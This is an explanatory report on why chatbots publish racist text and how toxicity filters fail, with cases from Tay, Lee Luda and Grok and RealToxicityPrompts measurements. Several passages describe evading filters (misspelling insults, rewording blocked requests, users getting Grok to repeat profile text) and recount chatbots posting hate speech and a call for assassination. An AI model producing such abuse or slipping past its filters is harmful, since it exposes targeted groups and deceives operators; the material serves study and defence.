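# Racist output from text generators and evasion of toxicity filters: failures, business costs and remedies

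## How text generators and toxicity filters work, and how each fails

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). A toxicity filter combines a classifier that scores text for toxicity with a rule for what to block, hide or send to a human reviewer. Toxicity means language that human raters label rude, disrespectful or hateful. Companies run toxicity filters on what people post online and on what language models write.

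Both kinds of program fail. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic comments on X and praised Adolf Hitler (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025). Adding one letter to an insult cut its score on a Google toxicity filter from 84% to 20%, although any reader would still have recognised the insult (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, 2017).

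### Predicting the next token

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. A reply of 200 tokens takes 200 rounds. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

P(reply | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

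The generator chooses each token because it plausibly follows the ones before it, and no step in this procedure checks whether the text is true or decent.

The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers have the model predict each next token in an enormous quantity of documents, and adjust its internal numbers to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. OpenAI puts the scale for one model at trillions of words and months of supercomputer time. The documents include news articles, code and internet forum conversations, according to Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, which compares the pretrained model to a very sophisticated autocomplete.

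Forum conversations contain abuse, as the archive of Civil Comments shows. The company, which hosted comment sections, closed in 2017 and released its archive. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, had raters label 1.8 million of the comments and found 8% of them toxic. Among comments that referred to gay people, the share was 28%. These figures do not carry over to the web as a whole, because the comments came from one host and the researchers picked some of them for mentioning identities. Still, a model that predicts such text well has to give abuse a fair probability after a hostile opening, and a higher one when the subject is a group that commenters often attack. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for continuing a racist prompt with more racism.

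Because the draw is random, a busy service will eventually produce even a very unlikely abusive continuation. If one reply in 10,000 is abusive, a chatbot that writes a million replies a day produces about 100 abusive ones, and a screenshot of one can be enough for a news story.

### From raw model to chatbot

After pretraining, a model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions, so developers put it through further stages before release. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists training data preparation, pretraining, post-training, and evaluation that continues after deployment. Many developers now add mid-training between pretraining and post-training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as training on a further 100 to 500 billion tokens of selected text, heavy on mathematics and code. It is meant to prepare the model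 for reasoning, so it has little direct bearing on abuse.

Developers shape a model's behavior in post-training. They first train it to write the assistant's side of dialogues between a user and an assistant. In preference training, which follows, raters or another model compare several answers to the same question, and the developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind of answer more probable. If raters consistently reject racist answers, those answers become rare.

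Post-training makes abusive output rare by adjusting the same internal numbers that pretraining set, but it does not remove the patterns that the abuse came from. A prompt unlike anything in post-training, or one that sets up a hostile character or scene, can make abuse more likely again.

The company that runs a chatbot can also steer it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. Every prediction the model makes then depends on those instructions as well as on the conversation. The company can rewrite the prompt in minutes and change the replies to every user at once, without retraining the model, but a bad instruction takes effect just as quickly. Shortly before Grok's antisemitic posts, xAI had added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", Czopek reported.

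A system prompt also cannot guarantee that a model will avoid an output, because it only changes how likely each output is. After the incident, Musk wrote that several hours of work on the system prompt had not solved the problem because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*. Musk had a reason to blame the old foundation model, since he promised a better one in the same message, but his remark is consistent with how system prompts work.

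### From raters' labels to a score

Toxicity filters start from human judgement. The best-documented example is Perspective, a free service that Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 and that Jigsaw will shut down on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Perspective scores comments for toxicity, and Perspective API's *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion".

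Hate speech is narrower than toxicity and means abuse aimed at people for a protected characteristic such as race or religion. Swearing at a stranger over a parking space is toxic but not hate speech. A courteous paragraph arguing that an ethnic group should lose the vote is implicit hate speech, meaning hateful content without slurs or swear words. Raters may call both toxic, but a classifier is more likely to catch the swearing. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) examined comments on which Perspective and human participants disagreed. Of the comments that Perspective scored high but people found harmless, 82% contained profanity. Among those that Perspective scored low but people found toxic, the largest group, at 39%, was attacks on identity. A company that installs a toxicity filter to stop racism is therefore using a tool designed for a related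 but different problem.

To build a classifier, developers first collect labels. For the Civil Comments archive, raters chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), Jigsaw showed each comment to ten people, and some to more than a hundred, and the final label is the share who judged the comment toxic (0.7 if seven out of ten did).

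The classifier then learns to reproduce those labels. It reads a comment and outputs a score *s* between 0 and 1, and training penalises the distance between *s* and the label *y*. A common penalty is cross-entropy:

loss = −[*y* log *s* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*)]

For a comment labelled 0.7, this quantity is smallest when the score is also 0.7. After this adjustment is repeated over millions of comments, the classifier associates features of text with raters' disapproval. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version built with 38 million labelled records.

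These associations explain why misspelling an insult can get it past a filter. Many classifiers split text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common insult is a token strongly linked to toxic labels, but a misspelled version breaks into fragments that seldom appeared in toxic comments, so the score drops. Lees and colleagues consider fixed vocabularies vulnerable to misspellings, emojis and other disguises, so they built their model to read raw bytes.

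The labels have weaknesses too. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude and likely to make someone leave a discussion, but the instructions to raters require only one of the two, according to Hartmann and colleagues. They also doubt that toxicity drives people away, citing an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time users spent there. Raters also disagree with one another. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) gave the same comments to three groups of American raters: those who identified as African American, as LGBTQ, and as neither. The groups' labels for comments about identity showed statistically significant differences. A score therefore estimates how a particular set of raters would have reacted, and a different set would have produced a somewhat different filter.

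### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

The operator of a toxicity filter sets a threshold, the score above which the filter acts, and decides what the filter does then. The Coral Project's commenting software, Talk, shipped with a default threshold of 0.8, according to the project's *Toxic Comments*. If a comment scored above that, Talk warned the commenter and offered a chance to rewrite it. If the new version also scored above 0.8, Talk withheld it until a moderator had reviewed it.

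A filter makes two kinds of mistake at any threshold. A false positive is harmless text that it flags, and a false negative is toxic text that it lets through. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic comments that the filter flags. The counts below are invented for a filter that checks 1,000 comments. Of these, 80 are toxic, matching the 8% that raters found toxic in the Civil Comments archive.

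| Threshold | Toxic and flagged | Toxic but missed (false negatives) | Harmless but flagged (false positives) | Harmless and passed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68 | 12 | 68 | 852 | 50% | 85% |
| 0.7 | 48 | 32 | 12 | 908 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 28 | 52 | 2 | 918 | 93% | 35% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 catches 20 more toxic comments but also flags 56 more harmless ones. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 flags ten fewer harmless comments but misses 20 more toxic ones. The classifier is the same in all three rows, so a vendor who quotes only precision or only recall leaves out half of the result.

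The trade-off exists because the scores of toxic and harmless comments overlap. Borkan and colleagues measure the overlap with a statistic called AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmless comment scores lower than a randomly chosen toxic one. An AUC of 1.0 means that some threshold separates the two perfectly, and 0.5 means that the classifier does no better than chance. They tested Perspective on simple artificial sentences and compared harmless sentences containing the word "homosexual" with toxic sentences from the rest of the set. The original 2017 model had an AUC of 0.43, which means that the harmless sentence usually got the higher score, a problem that changing the threshold cannot fix. A later version, which Jigsaw trained with extra examples to counter the bias, reached 0.91.

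The same statistical pattern also causes problems in text generators. Because commenters often attack gay people, a language model learns that abuse tends to follow the word "gay", and a classifier learns that the word is a sign of abuse.

A filter's precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all text that is toxic before filtering. If the same 80 toxic comments were spread among 10,000 comments instead of 1,000, the filter in the table would still catch 48 of them at a threshold of 0.7. At the same error rate, it would also flag about 129 of the 9,920 harmless comments, so its precision would fall from 80% to 27%.

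The meaning of a toxicity score also depends on how common toxic comments are. Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a GitHub user, describes the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive a comment as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw scaled the scores against a set of comments that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike any real forum. Suppose a score of 0.8 were exactly right for that even mix, so that the odds of a comment being toxic were 4 to 1. On a forum where 8% of comments are toxic, the odds would fall to 4 × (8/92), or about 0.35 to 1, a probability of 26%. Operators would do better to test thresholds on their own traffic than to read 0.8 as "80% likely".

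### Where companies place filters

Toxicity filters were first used on user posts. According to Google's *When computers learn to swear*, when Google launched Perspective, moderators at the *New York Times* were reading an average of 11,000 comments per day before they were published, and the paper allowed comments on only about a tenth of its articles. Perspective's scores let the moderators sort the queue and get through it faster. Mistakes at this stage can usually be corrected, because a person reviews what the filter holds back.

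Developers of language models then found other uses for toxicity filters. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, described two: measuring how often a model's output is toxic, and scoring training data so that developers can remove the worst of it before pretraining. She warned that developers can easily remove too much. People discuss and abuse some identities in the same places, so deleting toxic text also deletes much of the ordinary text about those identities. Hartmann and colleagues add that Perspective flags African-American English and LGBTQ content too readily, so the filtered training data contains less of both. Nobody reviews the false positives before the text is removed.

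On a running chatbot, an operator can check the user's prompt before it reaches the model, the model's reply before it reaches the user, or both. Many operators do this with a guard model, a language model that filters another model's inputs or outputs. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take a written policy as part of their input, so an operator can define hate speech specifically, whereas Perspective offered a general notion of toxicity. Whoever writes the policy is then responsible for the quality of the definition. A false positive on a prompt turns away someone with a legitimate question, perhaps about the history of a racist law, while a false negative on a reply lets abuse appear under the company's name.

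The check on replies is where the two failures meet. After Grok's posts in July 2025, xAI said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", as Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reported. With a filter in that position, an abusive reply becomes public only if the model writes it *and* the filter misses it:

rate of published abuse = rate of generated abuse × (1 − recall)

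If the earlier chatbot, which writes a million replies a day, 100 of them abusive, used the filter from the table at a threshold of 0.7, the filter would miss 40 abusive replies a day and block about 13,000 harmless ones. At 0.5, it would miss only 15 but block about 74,000 harmless replies. Because a well-trained model so rarely produces abuse, nearly everything the filter blocks is harmless, and an operator who hears complaints about blocked answers has a strong incentive to raise the threshold.

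Even these figures probably overstate how well the filter works, because they are calculated as if it catches the same share of a model's abuse as of a forum's. Post-training probably suppresses open slurs and swearing more thoroughly than politely worded hate, so a larger share of what remains would be polite, and toxicity classifiers tend to miss polite hate. The problem gets worse if the developer used the same classifier to filter both the training data and the output. The model learns from the abuse that the classifier missed in the training data, and the classifier then misses similar abuse in the output.

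## Recorded cases of chatbots and automated features publishing racist text

Since 2015, several well-known companies have taken down racist or otherwise abusive text that their own software had published. Some software repeated what users wrote, and some models learned abusive language from users or from old chat logs. In other cases, a company gave a chatbot bad instructions, the chatbot produced abuse because users asked for it, or a model drew on hostile text from elsewhere on the internet.

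### Features that repeat users' text

An automated feature can publish racist text without using a language model. In early 2015 Coca-Cola ran a Twitter campaign called #MakeItHappy, intended to replace negative tweets with cheerful pictures. When a tweet carried the hashtag, a program rearranged its characters into an image, such as a smiling mouse, evidently without checking what they spelled, and Coca-Cola's account posted the result.

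Gawker, a news and gossip site, first used Coca-Cola's #MakeItHappy feature to make the company's account post a statement of concern for the survival of the white race. It then built a Twitter bot that sent the campaign lines from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, which Coca-Cola's program also turned into pictures. This went on for several hours before Coca-Cola's staff noticed, according to The Drum's *Coca-Cola scraps #MakeItHappy Twitter promo following Gawker hijack* (2015). The Daily Meal's *Coca-Cola Learns A Lesson About Automated Marketing* (2015) reproduces pictures posted on 2 February and reports that Coca-Cola suspended the campaign on 4 February, so the feature may have stayed available after staff noticed the problem.

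Coca-Cola deleted the tweets and switched the feature off. In a statement, it blamed Gawker and called the bot an example of the online negativity that the campaign was meant to address. ClickZ's *Coca-Cola Duped Into Tweeting Racist Content* reported that Gawker's editor, Max Read, had already answered that complaint by comparing the stunt to asking a brand for a retweet, which the brand is free to refuse. The comparison is a little unfair, since no person at Coca-Cola had agreed to anything, but it does show the design fault, which was that the company let strangers publish under its name without keeping any way to refuse.

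A year later Coca-Cola invited people to caption animated images in an app that checked the captions against a long list of banned words. Veale (2024), in *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails*, describes how the writer Ian Bogost ran an English dictionary through the app to find out what it rejected. The banned words included "capitalism", "igloo" and "taco". Few of the banned words were offensive alone, but many could have formed part of a racist insult or an attack on the company. Coca-Cola had accepted many false positives to avoid another embarrassment.

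### Abusive users and chat logs

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot aimed at 18-to-24-year-olds, on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within 24 hours. By then Tay had posted ethnic slurs, denied the Holocaust and called for genocide against minorities in the United States. Veale writes that Microsoft started Tay off with inoffensive training text but also designed it to learn from the people who talked to it. Abusive users could therefore change what it said to everyone else. They also got Tay to repeat their own words, which produced some of its worst posts. Like Coca-Cola's pictures, those posts reproduced text from users rather than anything a model had learned.

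Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. The BBC's *Tay* quoted Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, as being "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets". Microsoft attributed the failure to a coordinated attack that had exploited a specific vulnerability, but it did not say what the vulnerability was, as The Next Web (2016) pointed out. So it is unclear how much of the abuse Tay had learned and how much it merely repeated.

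The role of filters is also unclear. Microsoft said it had built several into Tay and had stress-tested the bot with a small group of users. Veale argues that even a naive word filter would have caught the slurs. Microsoft's filters may have covered certain topics but not Tay's choice of words, or users may have found a way around them. The stress test was weak because a small group of invited testers is unlikely to behave like a crowd trying to make a bot say something outrageous.

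The startup Scatter Lab launched the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. The chatbot had the persona of a 20-year-old student and attracted more than 750,000 users. It referred to Black people by a Korean racial slur and told a user that it "really hates" lesbians, according to The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it ‘really hates lesbians’* (2021). The Star's *South Korean online chatbot suspended for hate speech* (2021) reported that users also complained about its remarks on disabled people and the #MeToo movement. Scatter Lab apologised and announced the service's suspension on 11 January 2021, 19 days after launch.

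News reports gave two explanations. A Korean news agency report kept in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, mainly blamed the training data. Scatter Lab had drawn that data from 10 billion conversations on KakaoTalk, South Korea's leading messaging app. DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* described Lee Luda as a chatbot that users had "hijacked". Some male users had steered it into sexual conversations, but that does not explain where the racial slur came from. Both explanations could be true, because a user's hostile message can bring out a pattern that the model learned from its training data.

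The logs also led about 400 people to sue Scatter Lab over privacy, according to The Korea Herald's *AI chatbot mired in legal dispute over data collection* (2021).

### Grok's change of instructions in July 2025

Grok's antisemitic posts are the most closely documented of these cases, because they appeared in public on X and xAI published an explanation four days later. On Friday 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had significantly improved Grok. Over the weekend, xAI added two instructions to its system prompt. One was the line about politically incorrect claims, which applied "as long as they are well substantiated". The other was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

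According to xAI, the decisive change came later, when engineers updated "an upstream code path" at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July (statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). Upstream code runs before the model and helps to assemble the model's input. The update brought back some old instructions that xAI had retired.

The worst posts followed on Tuesday. A troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg had mocked children who died in floods in Texas. Grok's reply treated the account as genuine and linked the Jewish surname to an antisemitic meme. A user then asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with "this problem", and Grok named Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. CBS News reported that Grok wrote several times that it had misidentified the woman but kept posting antisemitic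 comments about her, sometimes in the same conversation.

xAI said that the update had been live for 16 hours. That puts the end at about 3 p.m. Pacific time on Tuesday, which agrees with NPR's observation that Grok stopped posting text that afternoon. For a while it answered only with images, and then it stopped doing that as well. The company deleted posts, removed the line about politically incorrect claims and announced a hate-speech check on Grok's output. People could still use Grok in a private tab, according to Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. The public account came back on Saturday, when xAI apologised for "the horrific behavior that many experienced".

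The apology included a diagnosis. Engineers had run ablations, experiments in which they take out parts of a system to see which part causes an effect, and had traced the behavior to three of the old instructions. Grok was to:

- tell it like it is, without fear of offending people who are politically correct;
- understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply;
- reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

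None of the three instructions mentions Jews or Hitler. The second can do the most damage. If a thread on X is already antisemitic, a model told to match its tone is more likely to write an antisemitic reply. That reply then becomes part of the thread and makes the next one worse. xAI similarly said that the instructions made Grok reinforce hate speech already in a thread. The company removed the retired code, reworked the system and published the new system prompt.

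Several people doubted that instructions could explain so much. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University who used to work at Twitter, thought a change in training was more likely. He told Engadget, in *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, that relying on a single system prompt to prevent Nazi rhetoric would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". Mowshowitz (2025), in *No Grok No*, was confident that the line about politically incorrect claims would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and suspected that xAI had also been retraining the model. Both men commented before the apology and were discussing the line that outsiders had found in the published prompt. xAI later blamed three other lines.

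Mowshowitz also reported evidence that supports xAI's case. In all the reports he had seen, only the public account's output was abnormal, while Grok's replies in the private tab were normal. If both ran on the same model, the difference must have come from something outside the model, such as the instructions or posts it was given. But he also reported that, before the worst posts, Grok's replies to users had already accused Jewish executives of using Hollywood to spread subversive themes. This counts against xAI because it suggests the trouble may have started before the 16-hour window, perhaps with the weekend's changes.

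The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* called xAI's explanation "a flimsy excuse". It noted that the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if they had empirical support, and that xAI had disclosed little about Grok's training. xAI blamed the instructions and not the underlying model, which is hard to reconcile with Musk's own remark about "garbage" at the foundation model level. Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot Grok Doesn't Glitch It Reflects X* went further and argued that Grok was working as xAI had designed it to, by fitting in on a platform where antisemitism was common.

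The instructions most likely triggered the posts, and Grok's training probably made such posts easy to trigger. xAI's account explains why the worst abuse came on that particular Tuesday, but not why instructions to be blunt and match a thread's tone were enough to produce praise for Hitler. Only testing the same instructions on other models, or on an earlier Grok, could establish how much the training contributed.

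xAI's record gave people another reason for doubt. In May 2025 Grok had spent several hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, such as one about a baseball player's salary, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounted. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt. It promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review, Czopek reported. Less than two months later, if the July explanation is correct, a software update changed Grok's instructions anyway. A review of edits to the prompt does little good if other code can add to what the model reads.

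### Abuse on request

In March 2026 users found that they could get racist posts from Grok by openly asking for crude, unrestrained comments. Sky News analysed the chatbot's public replies and found profane attacks on Islam and Hinduism, as Harris (2026) reported in *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*. When users asked for comments about football clubs, Grok also falsely blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 people died, and blamed Rangers for the 1971 Ibrox stadium disaster. Manchester United complained to X about posts on the 1958 Munich air disaster.

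The immediate cause is clear because the requests were also public, but it is less clear why xAI's safeguards failed. Some similar requests got no reply, which Harris took as a possible sign that xAI had blocked certain terms. Such a block would explain the uneven results, since users could make the same request in other words.

X deleted the posts that Sky News had flagged, but it had announced no change to Grok's safeguards when Elliott covered the story in *Elon Musk’s Grok blasted for 'sickening' racist rants in 'vulgar' X trend*. Reuters reported in *X probes offensive posts by xAI’s Grok chatbot, Sky News reports* (2026) that, according to Sky News, X was investigating, and that neither X nor xAI immediately answered a request for comment. xAI had been part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, since February, so later legal complaints about Grok name SpaceX, as Barmann describes in *Two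 States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (2026).

When users objected to the Hillsborough post, Grok replied that it was not hate speech under UK law because football fans are not a protected group. A filter built to block only hate speech, like the check xAI had announced in July 2025, might let the football posts through, but it should have stopped the posts about religion.

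Epic Games reacted much faster when players coaxed slurs from a chatbot in its game *Fortnite*. On 16 May 2025 Epic added a Darth Vader character that could hold a conversation. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the character's lines and an ElevenLabs model spoke them in the voice of the late actor James Earl Jones, according to PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025). The slurs were homophobic, not racist, but a racist slur could have reached players the same way.

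According to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025), the character went live at 7 a.m. Eastern time, and a clip of it swearing was circulating by 8:30. About 40 minutes later, a player posted a clip of it using a homophobic slur. At 11:19, Epic announced that it had released a fix and that "this shouldn't happen again". In a statement in GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*, the company said it had released the fix within 30 minutes of the problem happening in the game. The announcement came more than two hours after the clip with the slur was posted, so Epic either announced the fix well after releasing it or counted the 30 minutes from a later event.

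Epic did not say what it had changed. It could not retrain Gemini in a morning, so it probably altered something outside the model, such as the character's instructions or a filter on its lines. Epic had also given parents a control to restrict conversations with the character. But it depended on Google for the model's underlying behavior, and the headlines named Epic and Disney.

### Text drawn in from outside

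Many chatbots now search the web or read other people's posts before they answer. The retrieved text goes into the model's input next to the user's question, so it can affect the answer as much as anything the user wrote.

xAI released Grok 4 the day after the earlier model's antisemitic posts, and within days it was giving its surname as "MechaHitler". It had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet, found the viral posts about "MechaHitler" and repeated the name. Deleting the original posts could not prevent this, because other people had already quoted and discussed them across the web. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation and its new instruction that Grok should not rely on outside sources for questions about its own identity.

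In August 2026 a Reddit user noticed that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results, gave advice on getting to safety when people searched that they were alone with someone of a certain origin. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice"*, repeated the searches and got similar results for an African and an Indian person. The advice was to leave the area or call the emergency services if they felt unsafe, though one summary added that being alone with another person is only a concern if one feels threatened.

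The cause is uncertain. AI Overviews draw on web pages, so the summaries may have reflected something in those pages. The model may instead have associated those origins with danger, or misclassified the searches as calls for help. Whatever the cause, a toxicity filter would have difficulty catching the advice, because each sentence is polite and could appear on a police website. The advice is racist because it was given in response to a person's origin, and a filter that checks only the answer cannot detect that.

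That same month, Grok posted a baseless criminal accusation against Musk and a call for his assassination. Users had apparently manipulated it into repeating text from their own profiles, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026). The reported messages were not racist, but the case is relevant because Grok published strangers' text under its own name, as Coca-Cola had eleven years earlier. Users could presumably have made Grok post racist text the same way, unless a filter on its replies had caught it.

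### How incident databases collect cases

Two public collections gather reports like these. Anyone can submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and most are news articles. The database groups all the reports about one event under one incident number. Tay is Incident 6, with 28 reports, including Microsoft's own apology, and Lee Luda is Incident 106, with 13. The number of reports measures how much people wrote about a case, not how much harm it did. Tay has more reports even though it ran for less than a day and Lee Luda ran for 19 days.

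The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that relies more on automation. Each entry links to news articles, and an AI system writes the summary and the reasons for classing the event as an incident. The OECD warns readers not to present the contents as its official view.

The monitor has at least two entries for Grok's posts of March 2026. OECD's *AI Chatbot Grok Generates Offensive and Harmful Content About Football Tragedies* focuses on the football posts, while OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* focuses on X's response. The first entry lists harm to the public interest and puts Grok's business function under "other". The second leaves out the public interest and puts Grok under customer service. A count of entries would therefore include this episode twice, and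 a breakdown by type of harm would depend on how the software classified the news that day.

Even the underlying articles are not all independent. Reuters attributed its account of the March posts to Sky News and said it could not immediately verify the Sky video. Elliott's article follows the Sky report closely, in places word for word. Several publications and two database entries therefore depend largely on Sky's reading of Grok's replies. That reading was probably right, since the posts were public and the clubs complained about them, but the extra reports add little evidence for it.

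### What case reports can establish

A single well-documented case proves that a failure can happen and sometimes shows how. How well it explains the cause depends on who could observe it.

| Case | Time until shutdown or fix | Basis for the stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Coca-Cola, February 2015 | Several hours to two days | Gawker described its own bot |
| Tay, March 2016 | Under 24 hours | Public exchanges, and a partial explanation from Microsoft |
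| Lee Luda, December 2020 | 19 days | News reports about its training data and users |
| Darth Vader, May 2025 | About 4 hours | Players' clips |
| Grok, July 2025 | 16 hours | xAI's own investigation |
| Grok, March 2026 | Unclear | Public requests and replies |
| Google AI Overviews, August 2026 | Unclear | None established |
| Grok and user profiles, August 2026 | Unclear | A press account of how users did it |

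Outsiders can see when a failure was caused by what users typed in public. Only the company can investigate causes in the training data or in the software between the user and the model, and it has an interest in the result. Microsoft blamed attackers, and xAI blamed an unauthorised edit in May 2025 and outdated code in July. These explanations may be true, but they also make each failure look like an accident that the company has already dealt with. DiResta, in *We're All Trying to Find the Guy Who Did This*, written after the May episode, called on companies to disclose when they manually adjust a model's behavior and to keep audit trails of its outputs. With such records, an outside investigator could have checked which instructions Grok was following on 8 July and when they had changed.

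Case reports also cannot establish how often a chatbot writes racist text. Calculating a rate requires counts of both abusive replies and all replies, and news reports rarely contain either. Tay is a partial exception, since it had tweeted more than 96,000 times before Microsoft suspended it, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. But the reports quote only a small selection of the tweets, and the headlines would have been much the same whether 100 of them were abusive (about 0.1%) or 10,000 (about 10%).

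The examples that reach the news are also the worst that anyone could find. Mowshowitz readily admitted that the Grok screenshots he collected were cherry-picked, and warned that some users might have hidden extra instructions in their messages that a screenshot would not show. Users can also try as often as they like. If each attempt has a probability *p* of producing abuse, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

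1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is one in 10,000 and there are 30,000 attempts, that chance is 95%. Reporters may never notice a much worse chatbot if it has few users. Similarly, the many entries for Grok do not by themselves prove that it writes more racist text than its competitors, because Grok replies in public, where anyone can search its posts, while most other chatbots reply in private.

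## Tests of how often language models produce toxic text

In a controlled test, researchers choose the prompts and score everything the model writes, so they can count all the replies as well as the abusive ones. News reports lack this count. In 2019 researchers made GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, produce racist text from contexts that had nothing to do with race. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured how often several models wrote toxic text when nobody was attacking them. Many later tests used the same method.

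### RealToxicityPrompts

The prompts came from OpenWebText, a public collection of about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The researchers scored its sentences with Perspective and, because toxic sentences are rare, drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale from 0 to 1. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens long, as a prompt. They classed text as toxic if it scored at least 0.5. About 22,000 prompts reached that level on their own, and about 77,000 scored lower.

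At least 27,000 of the 77,000 harmless prompts must be the openings of sentences that Perspective rated toxic as a whole, since half of the original sentences scored at least 0.5 but fewer than a quarter of the prompts did. Some end just after an opening quotation mark or the words "full of", which are harmless but can easily lead into an insult. The results are therefore a poor guide to how a model would continue an average sentence.

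Gehman and colleagues had five pretrained models write 25 continuations of each prompt, up to 20 tokens long, and scored those with Perspective too. They reported two measures:

- *expected maximum toxicity*, the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts;
- *toxicity probability*, the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, harmless prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, harmless prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
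|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 50% | 87% |
| CTRL, web style | 0.52 | 0.73 | 50% | 85% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia style | 0.49 | 0.71 | 44% | 82% |

GPT-3 was more than a thousand times the size of the GPT-2 model in the test but was no better at avoiding toxic text. Even without a prompt, every model produced text that scored above 0.5 for toxicity within 100 attempts.

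A toxicity probability of 48% does not mean that 48% of GPT-2's continuations were toxic. If each continuation has a 2% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one in 25 is:

1 − 0.98^25 ≈ 40%

If every continuation were equally likely to be toxic, the 48% figure would correspond to a rate of about 2.6% per continuation, and the 88% figure for toxic prompts to about 8%. The true averages must be somewhat higher because the risk varies between prompts. A prompt that produces toxic text 20 times out of 25 adds a lot to the average rate but counts only once in the toxicity probability.

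To find the source of the abuse, the researchers then scored the text that OpenAI had used to train GPT-2. They found that 4.3% of the documents were toxic, compared with 2.1% in OpenWebText, a copy of the collection built by other developers. OpenAI's collection had the higher rate even though the company had used a list of offensive Reddit forums to exclude pages. At least 40,000 of its documents had been shared on r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit had quarantined, and 4,000 on r/WhiteRights, which Reddit had banned.

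An experiment in the same paper comes close to proving that toxic training data causes toxic output, which the presence of toxic text in the data does not prove by itself. When Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on toxic documents only, its toxicity probability for harmless prompts rose from 48% to 77%. The prompt also affects toxicity. When CTRL wrote in the style of Wikipedia without a prompt, its text was much less toxic than the other models', but with a prompt from the web, its text was nearly as toxic as theirs.

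### Scores of recent chatbots

The five models of 2020 had none of the post-training that now teaches chatbots to decline such requests, so their scores are a poor guide to how current products behave. Researchers still use the 2020 prompts, usually the worst of them, to study how to make models less toxic. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), for example, used 1,199 especially challenging ones. A high score on such a subset is partly due to how the prompts were chosen.

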